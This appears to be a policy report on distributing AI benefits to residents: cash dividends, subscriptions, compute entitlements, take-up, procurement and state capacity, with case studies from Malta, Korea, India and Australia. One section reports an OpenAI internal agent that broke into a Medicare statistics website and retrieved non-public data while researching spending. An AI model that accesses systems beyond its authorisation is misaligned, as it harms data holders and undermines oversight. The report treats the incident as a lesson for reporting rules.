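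The $98 a month is $1,176 a year, nearly five times the $240 on offer, but people already get much of that value from free chatbots. For someone who doesn't use AI, $1,176 is probably far too high, because the people who stood to gain most have had the strongest reasons to start using it. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

If every user valued AI equally, the American usage rates would imply an average value of $482 per lower-income adult, $576 per middle-income adult and $776 per upper-income adult, counting non-users as zero. Lower-income adults would still gain the most as a share of income.

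Time saved at work is unlikely to be worth the same amount to everyone. In a US Census Bureau survey from March 2026, about a third of workers who had used AI in the past week said they had finished tasks one to two hours faster (Stepler, 2026, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*). Suppose AI saves two people an hour a week each for 48 weeks. At $12 an hour the time is worth $576, and at $60 an hour it is worth $2,880. If both work 40 hours a week, each gains time worth 2.5% of their pay, so the relative gap between them stays the same while both move ahead of people who don't use AI. But their employers may keep the gain by giving them more work.

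### Equal access with unequal results

Free access may even make some people worse off. Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some got an AI adviser that used GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had no average effect. Businesses that had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, while weaker businesses did about 8% worse. If her profits fell by 8%, a trader who makes $3,000 a year would lose $240, as much as the whole benefit in the country of 10 million.

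The difference came from which advice people followed. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the research, explains that stronger owners tended to act on suggestions specific to their business, while weaker owners more often followed generic recommendations. Cutting prices, a typical generic suggestion, can bring in customers but can also wipe out a small shop's profit.

Studies of employees usually find the opposite pattern. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support agents at a company that gave them AI-written suggestions resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved most, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. In a trial with management consultants, those who had been below average improved by 43% and those above average by 17%. *From Model Design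 to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a similar result, in which law students with lower grades gained most.

One reason for the difference is that an employer has already decided what the employee should work on. A support agent has to solve the customer's problem, and the software had learned from the replies of the company's best agents. A shopkeeper has to decide which problem matters, whether the advice suits her shop and when to ignore it. Another reason is that researchers judged the consultants on the quality of their work but the shopkeepers on sales and profit, which also depend on customers and competitors.

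The type of task can matter more than the person. The trial with consultants included a problem that the researchers chose because AI would get it wrong, and consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it. For a public assistant, this favours tasks whose answers can be checked, such as a benefits claim, over open-ended business advice. The Kenyan trial used a model from 2023, and newer models may ask better questions before they advise, so a government should repeat the trial with the assistant it plans to buy.

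AI also seems to help more people start businesses than succeed with them. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found, in records of over 12.8 million new Chinese firms, that more firms opened after ChatGPT's release. Small-scale and first-time founders accounted for the whole increase, but it was concentrated in places where people already had AI skills. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that AI brought in more founders working alone, but that the most successful ventures still came mostly from teams.

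### Three residents of the example country

The table below shows what $240 in each form is worth to three residents. It makes these assumptions:

- The low-income resident earns $12,000 and would not use AI even if it were free. She stands for 5 million people.
- The middle-income resident earns $30,000 and uses AI occasionally. He would pay $90 for a subscription and use $30 of a compute allowance. He stands for 3 million people.
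- The high-income resident earns $75,000, already pays $240 for a subscription and spends more than that on computing. She stands for 2 million people.
- A year's compute allowance sells for $160, the price with four buyers in the earlier example.
- The poorest half of the population gets 60% of spending on the AI-enabled service, as with South African schools, and the other half shares the rest equally. Everyone values the service at 90 cents per dollar.

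| Form | Low income, non-user | Middle income, occasional user | High income, heavy user | Average per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash dividend | $240 (2.00%) | $240 (0.80%) | $240 (0.32%) | $240 |
| Subscription at $240 | $0 (0%) | $90 (0.30%) | $240 (0.32%) | $75 |
| Subscription at $60, plus $180 in cash | $180 (1.50%) | $270 (0.90%) | $420 (0.56%) | $255 |
| Compute entitlement, no resale | $0 (0%) | $30 (0.10%) | $240 (0.32%) | $57 |
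| Compute entitlement, with resale | $160 (1.33%) | $160 (0.53%) | $240 (0.32%) | $176 |
| AI-enabled public service | $259 (2.16%) | $173 (0.58%) | $173 (0.23%) | $216 |

The percentages are shares of income. Subscriptions at the list price and compute that people can't sell both widen relative inequality, even though the state spends the same amount on everyone.

The package of a cheap subscription and $180 in cash has the highest average value, but half the population would be better off with cash alone. Compared with a $240 dividend, the package leaves the 5 million low-income residents $300 million worse off in total and everyone else $450 million better off. It is therefore the better choice only if the government values a dollar to a low-income resident at less than 1.5 times a dollar to the people who gain. One common rule weights each dollar in inverse proportion to the recipient's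 income, which makes the losses count for about three times as much as the gains.

This ranking depends on the assumption that low-income residents get nothing from the subscription. If each of them valued it at more than $60, all three residents would prefer the package to cash. The assumption is too pessimistic for the United States, where 41% of lower-income adults use chatbots. But if 41% of this group used the subscription and valued it at $90, the average value across the group would be $37. Two-thirds of them would have to use it for the average to reach $60.

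A government that can tax by income doesn't have to wait for that. It could take $150 from each high-income resident and pay each low-income resident $60. The low-income resident would then have $240, the same as with the dividend, and the other two would have $270 each.

The service ranks first for the low-income resident only if she values it at more than 83 cents per dollar. Medicaid recipients got 22 to 47 cents of benefit per dollar, while American tutoring trials found benefits worth several times the cost, so the ranking depends on which service the government chooses.

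### Gains and losses through wages

For many people, AI's effect on their pay will matter more than anything in the table. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy with three kinds of workers. As AI improves, pay falls for people whose tasks it can do, such as translators and routine coders. It rises in line with the economy for workers such as nurses and managers, and faster for the people who build AI. A translator who earns $30,000 and takes a 10% pay cut loses $3,000, or 12.5 times the dividend.

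An equal dividend is a poor way to compensate displaced workers, since most of it goes to people who have lost nothing. Because the economy as a whole grows in the model, taxing the winners to compensate displaced workers could leave every group better off. The tax rate needed depends on what the government promises. If it promises to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the rate rises at first, then falls as the winners' pay grows and the same sum becomes a smaller share of it. If it promises that displaced workers will share equally in the growth, the rate has to keep rising.

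The model also gives a reason not to rely only on taxing AI companies' profits. If one company controls AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than displaced workers' losses, so compensating those workers early on also requires taxing well-paid workers. In the model, displaced workers are assumed to find other jobs at lower pay, and taxes on wages are assumed not to discourage work. In practice, some people would be out of work for a while, which would make compensation more expensive.

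### Countries that own little AI

Most people live in countries that own little AI, so a dividend that the United States or China pays its own citizens would not reach them. Growiec and colleagues model foreign ownership by subtracting *ζ*, the share of a country's AI income that belongs to foreigners. If AI earns $5 billion in a country and *ζ* is 90%, residents receive $500 million. A 20% tax on residents' AI income would raise $100 million, while the same tax on all AI income earned in the country would raise $1 billion.

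Access to AI crosses borders more easily than dividends do, but it is also unequal. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in early 2026, with rates of 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. The American figure is well below the 49% in the chatbot survey, partly because Microsoft starts from data its own software collects instead of asking people. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, 27.5% of working-age people used AI in the richer Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. The gap grew to 12.1 percentage points from 9.8 in the first half of 2025, the earliest period in Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026).

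Language is part of the reason. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, people in Malawi and Laos use AI less than people in countries with similar incomes and internet access because it works less well in their main languages. Paying for better models in such languages could help millions of people at once, and no individual user could buy those models with a cash dividend.

Free access would still miss many of the poorest people, because nearly 4 billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or digital skills to use AI. Cash would be worth most to these same people. For someone who lives on $2.15 a day, $240 is 31% of annual income. Gethin estimates that people in the poorest fifth of the world's population each receive only about $120 a year in public services.

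## Getting people to take up the benefit

A free subscription doesn't help a resident who never uses it. Take-up is often well below 100% even when the benefit is money for food. It could be even lower for a product that many people never asked for.

### Why people miss out

Some people don't know that a benefit exists or that they qualify. Others give up because the form is long, or because they feel ashamed to need help. There is little shame in claiming a benefit that every resident gets, but an older person may still dislike asking a stranger how a chatbot works.

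The benefit may also be worth too little to bother with. Suppose a resident values her time at $15 an hour. She will spend up to six hours claiming the paid version of a chatbot if it is worth $90 a year to her, but only up to 80 minutes if it is worth $20. Better information and simpler forms help people who would want the benefit if it were easy to get, but they do little for people who don't want it, who would be better off with cash.

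### A trial of help with applications

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-up and Targeting*, tested two of these explanations on 30,000 elderly Americans who probably qualified for food benefits under SNAP but had not enrolled. They told one group it was likely to be eligible, gave a second group the same information and an offer of help with the application, and gave a third group neither.

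| What people received | Enrolled within nine months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| Information | 11% |
| Information and help with applying | 18% |

In the trial reported in *SNAP Take-up and Targeting*, information raised enrolment by 5 percentage points. Help from Benefits Data Trust staff, who filled in applications with people over the phone, added another 7, so both a lack of information and the effort of applying had kept people out. People who enrolled through the trial qualified for an average of $1,300 a year. Even so, 82% of those offered help did not enrol. Some may not have qualified, and others may never have read the letter they were sent.

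Economists disagree about whom these obstacles deter. As Finkelstein and Notowidigdo explain, standard theory predicts that a tedious form will deter people who are relatively well off and leave the money for those who need it most. Behavioural economists expect the opposite, because people who are ill or short of money have less attention to spare for paperwork. In the trial, the people who responded to information or help qualified for smaller benefits and were less sick than those who enrolled without either. This fits the behavioural view, since the letters and phone calls mostly reached people who needed the benefit somewhat less. Governments will probably have to do more than send letters to reach their most isolated residents.

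### Subsidised internet in the United States

The closest precedent for subsidised AI access is the Affordable Connectivity Program, which took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of low-income American households from the end of 2021. At its peak, it enrolled about 23 million households, roughly 45% of those eligible.

Most participants already had some kind of connection. In a survey by the Federal Communications Commission, the agency in charge, 68% of participants said they had previously had either no internet or an unreliable service. Only about a fifth had had none at all. If only those households count as newly connected, the government paid $150 a month for each one ($30 ÷ 0.2). The rest of the money still helped poor families by leaving them more to spend on other things, but cash would have done the same.

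The money ran out in 2024. The agency stopped taking applications in February, and the full discount ended after April. In the survey, 77% of participants had said that losing it would make them change their plan or drop their internet service. Charter, a cable company with about 5 million customers in the programme, lost some 260,000 internet customers over the next two quarters and blamed the end of the subsidy for much of the loss. The loss was equal to about 5% of its subsidised customers, which suggests that most of them would have paid for a connection anyway, though some may have moved to cheaper plans or cut back elsewhere to pay the bill.

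A free AI assistant could also easily reach high enrolment by signing up mostly people who already use a free chatbot, so its success is better measured by how many users are new to AI.

### How many people cash reaches

In 2020, the US tax agency sent out about 160 million first-round pandemic payments within a few months. Most recipients did not have to claim the money, because the agency already had their details from a tax return or a pension. People who earned too little to file a return often had to register online, so those who missed out were among the poorest. That September, the agency wrote to about 9 million people who might have missed out.

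Alaskans must apply for the state's dividend each year. In recent years, about 600,000 of the state's 740,000 people, or 81%, have received it. Take-up among eligible people is higher, since newcomers, some prisoners and people who have been away for long periods don't qualify. A new $240 dividend that people had to apply for would probably reach a smaller share of eligible people, because Alaska's is usually at least $1,000 and residents have had more than 40 years to get used to it. The 95% take-up assumed for cash in the earlier formula is realistic only if most people get the money without having to apply.

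Another advantage of cash is that people have the benefit once the money is in their bank account, whereas an AI account only gives them a chance to benefit.

### Enrolment, first use and regular use

An access programme can report how many people enrolled, how many used the service at least once, or how many still use it months later. Enrolment is the easiest to count but the least informative, because a state could open 10 million accounts overnight without anyone using them. First use is a better measure of take-up, but it includes people who ask a question or two out of curiosity and never return.

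Regular use is the closest measure of the benefit, because a subscription worth $90 a year provides that value only to someone who uses it throughout the year. A reasonable measure would be the share of eligible residents who used the service in at least three of the past four weeks, counted three months after they joined. This would miss a tenant who uses the assistant only twice, to understand an eviction notice, and keeps her home as a result, so a government should also survey occasional users about what they gained.

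### What Malta has reported

Malta has published two sets of figures for its course, which leads to a free year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft's assistant. The earlier set comes from The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026), and the later set comes from a parliamentary answer reported in Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI*.

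| | After seven weeks | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied or started | Over 29,000 | About 50,000 |
| Completed the course | 15,839 | About 32,000 |
| Completed, as a share of those who started | 55% | 64% |
| Completed, as a share of all residents | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Activated the subscription | Not published | Not published |
| Use it regularly | Not published | Not published |

By November, about 7% of those eligible (people aged 14 and over) had finished the course. About 2,300 people a week completed it at first, but fewer than 1,000 a week did between July and November. Summer holidays may explain part of the slowdown, but schemes also tend to attract their keenest users first.

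Nobody outside the government and the suppliers can tell how many of the 32,000 use what they earned. People who finish the course receive a code by email and must redeem it, according to Expatax's *Malta Offers Eligible Residents a Free Year of ChatGPT Plus*, so some will have passed without ever activating it. The government has refused to publish its agreement with OpenAI, as Illum reports, and has not said what it pays. Unused codes cost public money if the government pays for each code it issues, but not if it pays only for activated accounts.

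### Korea before its launch

South Korea's service opens on 15 December 2026, so no usage figures exist yet. The project aims for at least 10 million monthly users, as 박 reports in *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동* (2026). The three company groups will have only 17 days from launch to reach their year-end targets of 5 million each. People will probably have to sign up for each service separately, according to 안, so someone who tries all three could be counted three times in the combined total. The ministry should publish how many different people use at least one of the services.

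Surveys before the launch gave conflicting signs of demand. *SKT ‘모두의AI’ 기대감 높다* (홍, 2026) reports that SK Telecom surveyed 1,064 of its own subscribers, and more than eight in ten said they intended to use its service. But *챗GPT·제미나이에 익숙한데* (윤, 2026), published in October, covers a survey in which only one respondent in ten knew what the programme was, and most had already used ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. The low awareness is the more useful warning, because people commit to nothing when they tell a company they intend to use a free product.

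The price has also become uncertain. *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스* (안, 2026) reports that the ministry promised free, unlimited use of the basic chatbot and public-service agents in its July terms. On 1 December, President Lee Jae-myung told his cabinet that a completely free service was undesirable because people undervalue free things. *李 “무료 반대”* (최, 2026) reports that he suggested users might pay and get the money back, possibly as credit to spend in local shops.

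A refundable charge could discourage the people Korea most wants to reach, because they would need the money in advance and would have to trust that they would get it back. Enrolment in food stamps rose by about 25% when the US government stopped making households pay for part of the stamps' value. Lee's concern about waste is reasonable, but a government can deal with unused accounts by changing how it pays the supplier, without charging users.

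### Who a course and a digital identity keep out

Malta's conditions are demanding for someone who rarely uses a computer. The government's page, *AI for All*, lists an active eID account, the state's digital identity, as a requirement. Zheng (2026), in *How to Claim One Year of ChatGPT Plus in Malta*, tells applicants to have ready a password, a phone or app for a second login check, the number on the back of their identity card and a personal email address. The course runs on Coursera, a commercial teaching website.

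Small difficulties at each step of a sign-up process add up. Suppose a resident must log in, pass the identity check, open a course account, finish the modules, find the emailed code and redeem it. If she has a 95% chance of managing each of the six steps, she has a 74% chance of getting a subscription (0.95⁶). At 80% a step, her chance is 26%. In practice, about 18,000 of Malta's 50,000 applicants had not completed the course by November, though some may still be working through it. Malta has not published their ages or incomes, so nobody can say whether older and poorer residents are more likely than others to drop out.

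The Government of Malta (2026) makes a serious argument for the course, which is that pairing lessons with free access turns an unfamiliar idea into a practical everyday aid. In BusinessNow.mt's *I tried Malta’s new AI literacy course*, a reviewer who already used AI regularly still found the course worthwhile and was pleased to take it in Maltese. That is one person's opinion, and she was not the kind of resident the course is meant to help.

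The training has to raise each user's benefit enough to make up for the people it deters. If 6 million people would use an assistant without training but only 3 million would with it, each user would have to gain twice as much. Malta could test this by letting a random group of applicants skip the training, then comparing how many people in each group still use the assistant six months later.

Teaching people face to face would avoid some of these obstacles. HelpAge International's *An inclusive digital future for older people* (2026) describes a pilot with more than 4,000 older people in 110 Indian villages. In the United States, OpenAI and a charity for older people are offering free workshops to 1,000 people in ten cities, according to OpenAI's *Helping older adults use AI in everyday life*. A national programme would be far larger than either, but it need not be expensive. If a teacher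 costs $48 an hour and teaches ten people for two hours, each place costs $9.60. Classes for 2 million residents would then cost about $19 million, less than 1% of the $2.4 billion windfall, plus room rent.

### Paying for residents or for users

In the country of 10 million, take-up decides whether a cheap subscription beats cash. Suppose again that the subscription is worth $90 to each user and that 95% of the money arrives. At a price of $60 per resident, the earlier formula gives these values per dollar budgeted:

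- at 90% take-up, 0.90 × 0.95 × 1.50 = $1.28
- at 30% take-up, 0.30 × 0.95 × 1.50 = $0.43

Cash delivers 93 cents per dollar spent, so the subscription does better only if more than 65% of residents use it. At the list price of $240, the subscription would deliver 32 cents at 90% take-up and 11 cents at 30%, and it would deliver less than cash even if everyone used it. The estimate for 90% take-up is somewhat high, because the last people to sign up probably value the assistant less than the first.

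The result changes if the state pays only for active users:

| Contract | Cost at 90% take-up | Cost at 30% take-up | Value per dollar at 90% | Value per dollar at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 per resident | $600 million | $600 million | $1.28 | $0.43 |
| $60 per active user | $540 million | $180 million | $1.43 | $1.43 |
| $200 per active user | $1.8 billion | $600 million | $0.43 | $0.43 |

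At 30% take-up, paying $60 per active user instead of per resident would save the state $420 million, enough to pay every resident another $42 in cash.

A supplier that expects few users will charge more for each one. The bottom row shows the price at which it would earn the same $600 million from 3 million users as from a contract covering everyone. The state would save nothing at that price, and would pay three times as much if the service became popular. A compromise is a fixed fee of $150 million plus $50 for each active user. That would cost $300 million at 30% take-up and $600 million at 90%, so the supplier would earn more by attracting people. Lee similarly said that companies with a guaranteed sum have no reason to work hard.

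The contract has to define an active user carefully. KakaoTalk has about 48 million users, and the websites and apps of KT's partners have more than 60 million between them, according to 서. If a company were paid for each person who opened the assistant once a month, it could put the button where some of those users would press it by accident. Counting only people who come back in most weeks would make it harder to profit from accidental presses, and an independent auditor could check a sample of accounts.

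Paying the supplier per user also encourages it to recruit whoever is cheapest to reach. It would get the same $50 for an office worker who already uses ChatGPT as for a 75-year-old who needs an afternoon of help. The state could pay more for people who have never used AI, or fund libraries and charities to teach them.

### A checklist for any proposal

1. Does enrolment happen by default? The state can pay cash to everyone in its tax, pension and benefit records, and offer a short form to people who appear in none of them. It can open AI accounts the same way, provided it pays only for those that people use.
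2. Can people get help in person? The budget should name the libraries, post offices or charities that will provide it, and pay for their staff.
3. Is there a way in without a computer or digital identity? SK Telecom's phone line is one example, and KT's service will also work on television, 김 (2026) reports in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV*. Residents should be able to enrol on paper too, or ask a relative to do it for them.
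4. Will the government report regular use by income and age? It should publish the figures every three months, along with the number of users who are new to AI and the cost of each. A statistics office can collect incomes through a sample survey, so that no one has to link people's conversations to their tax records.

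## Checking whether the state can deliver

Residents who claim a benefit may still not receive it, because officials steal part of the money, reject the wrong people or buy a product that doesn't work. The four forms require different things of a government, and cash requires the fewest.

| Form | What the government must be able to do | What a mistake could cost the country of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
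| Cash dividend | Keep an accurate register of residents and pay into accounts they can reach | If 2% of the names are dead or invented, $48 million a year |
| Public AI access | Negotiate a contract, check that the supplier keeps to it, and help users who get stuck | If it pays $80 for a subscription it could have had for $60, $200 million a year |
| Compute entitlement | Measure each resident's use, settle disputes and, if people may sell, supervise a market | If the meter overstates use by 5%, residents lose $114 million of computing a year |
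| AI-enabled public service | All of the above, plus test the service on users, hear appeals and employ staff who can overrule the software | A wrong refusal could cost one family far more than $240 |

A government needs time to buy a service well. South Korea's science ministry planned only one month between choosing its chatbot operators and opening a test version. It also left the operators to estimate how many people would use the service, according to Nam.

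### Smartcard payments in India

A better payment system can pay for itself quickly. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) reports an experiment in which the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh introduced smartcards in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. The cards covered pensions and wages from a programme that guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. Recipients proved who they were with a fingerprint, and locally hired bank staff paid them in their own village.

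After two years, only about half of payments used the new smartcard system. Even so, workers in the smartcard areas got their wages six to ten days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Their households earned 24% more from the programme, although the government spent no more on it. Leakage, the share of money that never reaches recipients, fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%, which implies that it was about 31% in areas without the cards.

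More people also got work. Officials had been reporting jobs in the names of people who did no work and received no pay. Once releasing the money required a worker's fingerprint, officials who wanted to report work had more reason to provide it.

The system cost the jobs programme about $4 million. It saved workers time worth $4.5 million, and leakage fell by $38.5 million a year. The drop in leakage moves money from corrupt officials to workers, so it counts as a gain only if the government cares more about the workers than about the officials.

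In villages that switched to the new system, payments sped up even for people without a card, but theft fell only among people with one. This comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that a country could speed up its payments by reorganising them, without collecting fingerprints. The results may be hard to repeat elsewhere. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* notes that Andhra Pradesh was better run than many Indian states and put a lot of political effort into the project.

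If as much cash leaked as in the areas without cards, an AI subscription could deliver more value than cash. The earlier calculation used a 98% arrival rate for cash, which gave 93 cents of value per dollar. If only 69% arrives, the value drops to 66 cents, less than the 71 cents from a $60 subscription that half of residents use. But a government that loses nearly a third of its cash to theft may also overpay its suppliers. If it paid $80 for the same subscription, residents would get only 53 cents of value per dollar, less than they would get from cash.

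### Identity checks in Jharkhand

Stricter identity checks did much more harm in another Indian state, Jharkhand, where households had to pass a fingerprint check to buy subsidised grain. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) found that corruption fell, but that 1.5 million to 2 million genuine recipients lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

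The reforms came in two stages. The state introduced the first in random order. At that stage, the check alone did not reduce theft, and people who had not registered an identity number received about 10% less. In the second, the state used electronic records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and delivered that much less. Leakage then fell sharply, but so did the amount households received. Some shopkeepers had already sold the missing grain and had none left to hand over.

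The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors argue on the website Ideas for India that summaries of this research gave the false impression that an experiment had shown a fall in theft. They are right that the experiment did not show this, because theft fell only in the second stage, which the state did not randomise. The evidence for the fall is therefore weaker than the evidence from Andhra Pradesh.

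How a state treats people who fail an identity check matters more than the technology it uses. Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no card, while in Jharkhand people who failed the check could leave without grain.

A finance ministry can easily mistake this harm for success. Suppose the country of 10 million introduces an identity check that removes 200,000 invented names from its register and wrongly rejects 100,000 real residents. The budget will show a saving of $72 million, but $24 million of that is money residents should have received. To distinguish legitimate savings from wrongful rejections, the ministry could visit a random sample of people who have stopped collecting their payments.

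### Indonesia's switch from rice to vouchers

A reform can also help the poorest people mainly at their neighbours' expense. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Food Vouchers*, studied 105 Indonesian districts where the government replaced rice deliveries to poor households with electronic vouchers, again in random order. Households could spend the vouchers, worth about as much as the rice, on rice and eggs at private shops. In the voucher areas, households on the government's list received 46% more assistance, and poverty among the poorest 15% of households fell by 20%.

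The gain came from aid that other households used to get, not from less theft. *Food vs. Food Stamps* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the research, found that overall leakage did not change, although the programme became much cheaper to run. Village leaders had often shared the rice with households that were not on the official list, but the vouchers went only to those on it. Benjamin Olken, one of the researchers, told MIT News (2023) that "other people are losing out". For example, if 73 households share 50 rations equally, each gets 68% of a ration. If the 50 households on the list then get full rations, they receive 46% more and the other 23 get nothing.

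Sharing a benefit leaves less for the intended recipients if the list of recipients is accurate, but it protects poor families whom the list has missed. For the same reason, a ministry that bans people from sharing AI accounts could be making a mistake, because the ban could cut off a grandmother who relies on her grandson's login.

### How Australia's Robodebt scheme failed

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a computer system, which became known as Robodebt, to reclaim benefits it believed it had overpaid. The system divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as what they had earned each fortnight.

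Averaging income over a year works only for people with a steady income. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. The system spreads her A$26,000 over the year, calculates that she was earning A$1,000 a fortnight while she claimed, and sends her a bill. Officials used to check such cases with employers, but under Robodebt people like her had to prove the calculation wrong themselves, often with payslips that were several years old.

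The government unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Bernard Murphy, the federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021. It had collected A$751 million of that.

The scheme lasted four years despite repeated warnings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would be unlawful. People who had received bills began to complain publicly in late 2016, and in 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal but continued the scheme, and the rulings were not public. The government gave in only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her bill in the Federal Court with help from a legal aid service.

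Better AI would not have prevented this, because the computer calculated correctly but applied an unlawful rule. An official who misunderstands a rule affects only their own cases, while software applies the same mistake to everyone. The one advantage is that once a government admits the error, it can find every affected case if it has kept a record of how the system reached each decision.

### New York's chatbot

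A chatbot that New York City launched for business owners in October 2023 gave advice that would have led them to break the law. Reporters at The Markup, a technology news site, tested it and published the results in March 2024. The chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and landlords that they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI software and used the city's web pages to write fluent answers, but no one checked those answers against the law before users saw them. The city kept the chatbot online after the report and added stronger warnings. It is unknown how many owners followed its advice. Unlike Robodebt's victims, who at least received a bill they could dispute, someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out that it was wrong.

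### What current models change

Newer models make far fewer mistakes, but they still make some on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

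If a benefits chatbot did as well as those models on a single try, it would give 20,000 to 40,000 wrong answers to a million queries. The 86% applies to groups of four related questions, and the models failed to stay right in about one group in seven. If the million queries fell into 1,000 common types, about 140 would sometimes get a wrong answer. Two tenants in the same position could then ask about the same benefit in different words, and only one would learn that she was entitled to it.

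These figures are only a rough guide, since the test questions are not benefit queries. The researchers picked questions that at least one model had already got wrong, which makes the test harder than ordinary use. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved images, and most benefit queries are text, although many claimants send photographs of forms and payslips. But benefit rules are more complicated than the test questions, and people leave out important facts when describing their own situation, as users did in the British study of medical chatbots.

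A government can reduce the harm without checking every answer. If an official spends five minutes on each answer at $48 an hour, checking all million costs $4 million. If 100,000 of them tell people they don't qualify, checking only those costs $400,000. These are the most important to check, because a person who is wrongly told they don't qualify will probably not apply, so the mistake will never show up in an appeal.

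Users also need an easy way to reach a person. Healthdirect Australia, a public health information service, has built an AI assistant that lets people switch to a nurse at any point.

### The Medicare breach and incident reporting

Governments also need to find out quickly when an AI system does something it shouldn't. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until three months later.

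| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Until the prime minister's office and national cyber security officials knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

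The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also faults the government, whose procedures worked well for deliberate attacks but were not designed for this kind of incident. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy.

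The review recommends that Australia consider making AI companies report safety incidents by a fixed deadline. The government has since announced a regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that do not report quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to test the models and investigate incidents. Officials may also be reluctant to penalise a company when millions of residents depend on its assistant.

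A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of recording the breach, Services Australia would have heard about it 26 days sooner. The first 54 days would have passed anyway, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the breach. A government that runs services on AI therefore needs to monitor its own systems and require suppliers to search their records for incidents regularly. Its contracts should also name an officer whom the supplier must phone at any hour, and the two sides should practise the call.

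### Using AI to make the state more capable

AI may help governments with some of the tasks they do badly, which weakens the argument that countries with weak administrations should stick to simple benefits. Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence* lists modest examples. The agency's software warns people when a page is missing from an uploaded document, sorts scanned images and turns written forms into data. These tasks are a sensible place to start because errors in them are usually easy to notice and fix.

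There is less evidence that AI helps catch fraud. The Australian National Audit Office reported that an AI model had helped identify eight potential cases of fraud or non-compliance in Medicare, worth an estimated A$5.2 million. The health department identified 3,779 cases in total in 2024–25. The eight cases were large, averaging A$650,000, but were still only suspected. The audit office also reported that the department had not assessed whether AI could strengthen its compliance work.

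Whether AI improves administration depends on what officials do with its output. Suppose the country of 10 million uses AI to search its register for duplicates, and the system flags 20,000 names. Half are duplicates, and half are real people with similar details. If staff spend 15 minutes checking each name, at $48 an hour, the review costs $240,000 and removing the duplicates saves $2.4 million a year. If the system deletes all 20,000 names automatically, the recorded saving doubles to $4.8 million a year, but 10,000 real people lose their dividend.

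The experiment in Andhra Pradesh suggests that such investments can bring results within two years, soon enough for a politician to take credit for them. But a government that can't tell whether its software works could spend a lot of money and end up less capable than before, especially if it has already let go the staff who used to do the work.

### A readiness test

Cash and in-kind distribution each need their own test, which a government should run before committing to the full budget. The thresholds below are judgements that a ministry can adjust.

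| Form | Signs that the state is ready | Signs that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Cash dividend | In a trial with 10,000 people chosen at random, at least 97% confirm within a week that the money has arrived. Anyone who fails the identity check can prove who they are another way and get paid within days. | The register has more names than the census counted. Officials know how much they sent but not how much arrived. |
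| Public AI access | The ministry has its own figures on use, has compared several bids and can cancel the contract if the service is poor. Users can reach a helpline in their own language. | Only the supplier knows how many people use the service. The launch date was set before anyone tested it on the public. |
| Compute entitlement | An independent meter agrees with the supplier's to within 1%. In a trial market, residents can sell and receive their money within days. | The supplier can change how much use a credit covers. Only one company is willing to buy residents' allowances. |
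| AI-enabled public service | Staff can reverse a decision the same day, and records show that they do. When an appeal succeeds, the agency looks for similar cases and corrects those too. | People must disprove the computer's figures to keep their benefit. The agency loses appeals and carries on as before. |

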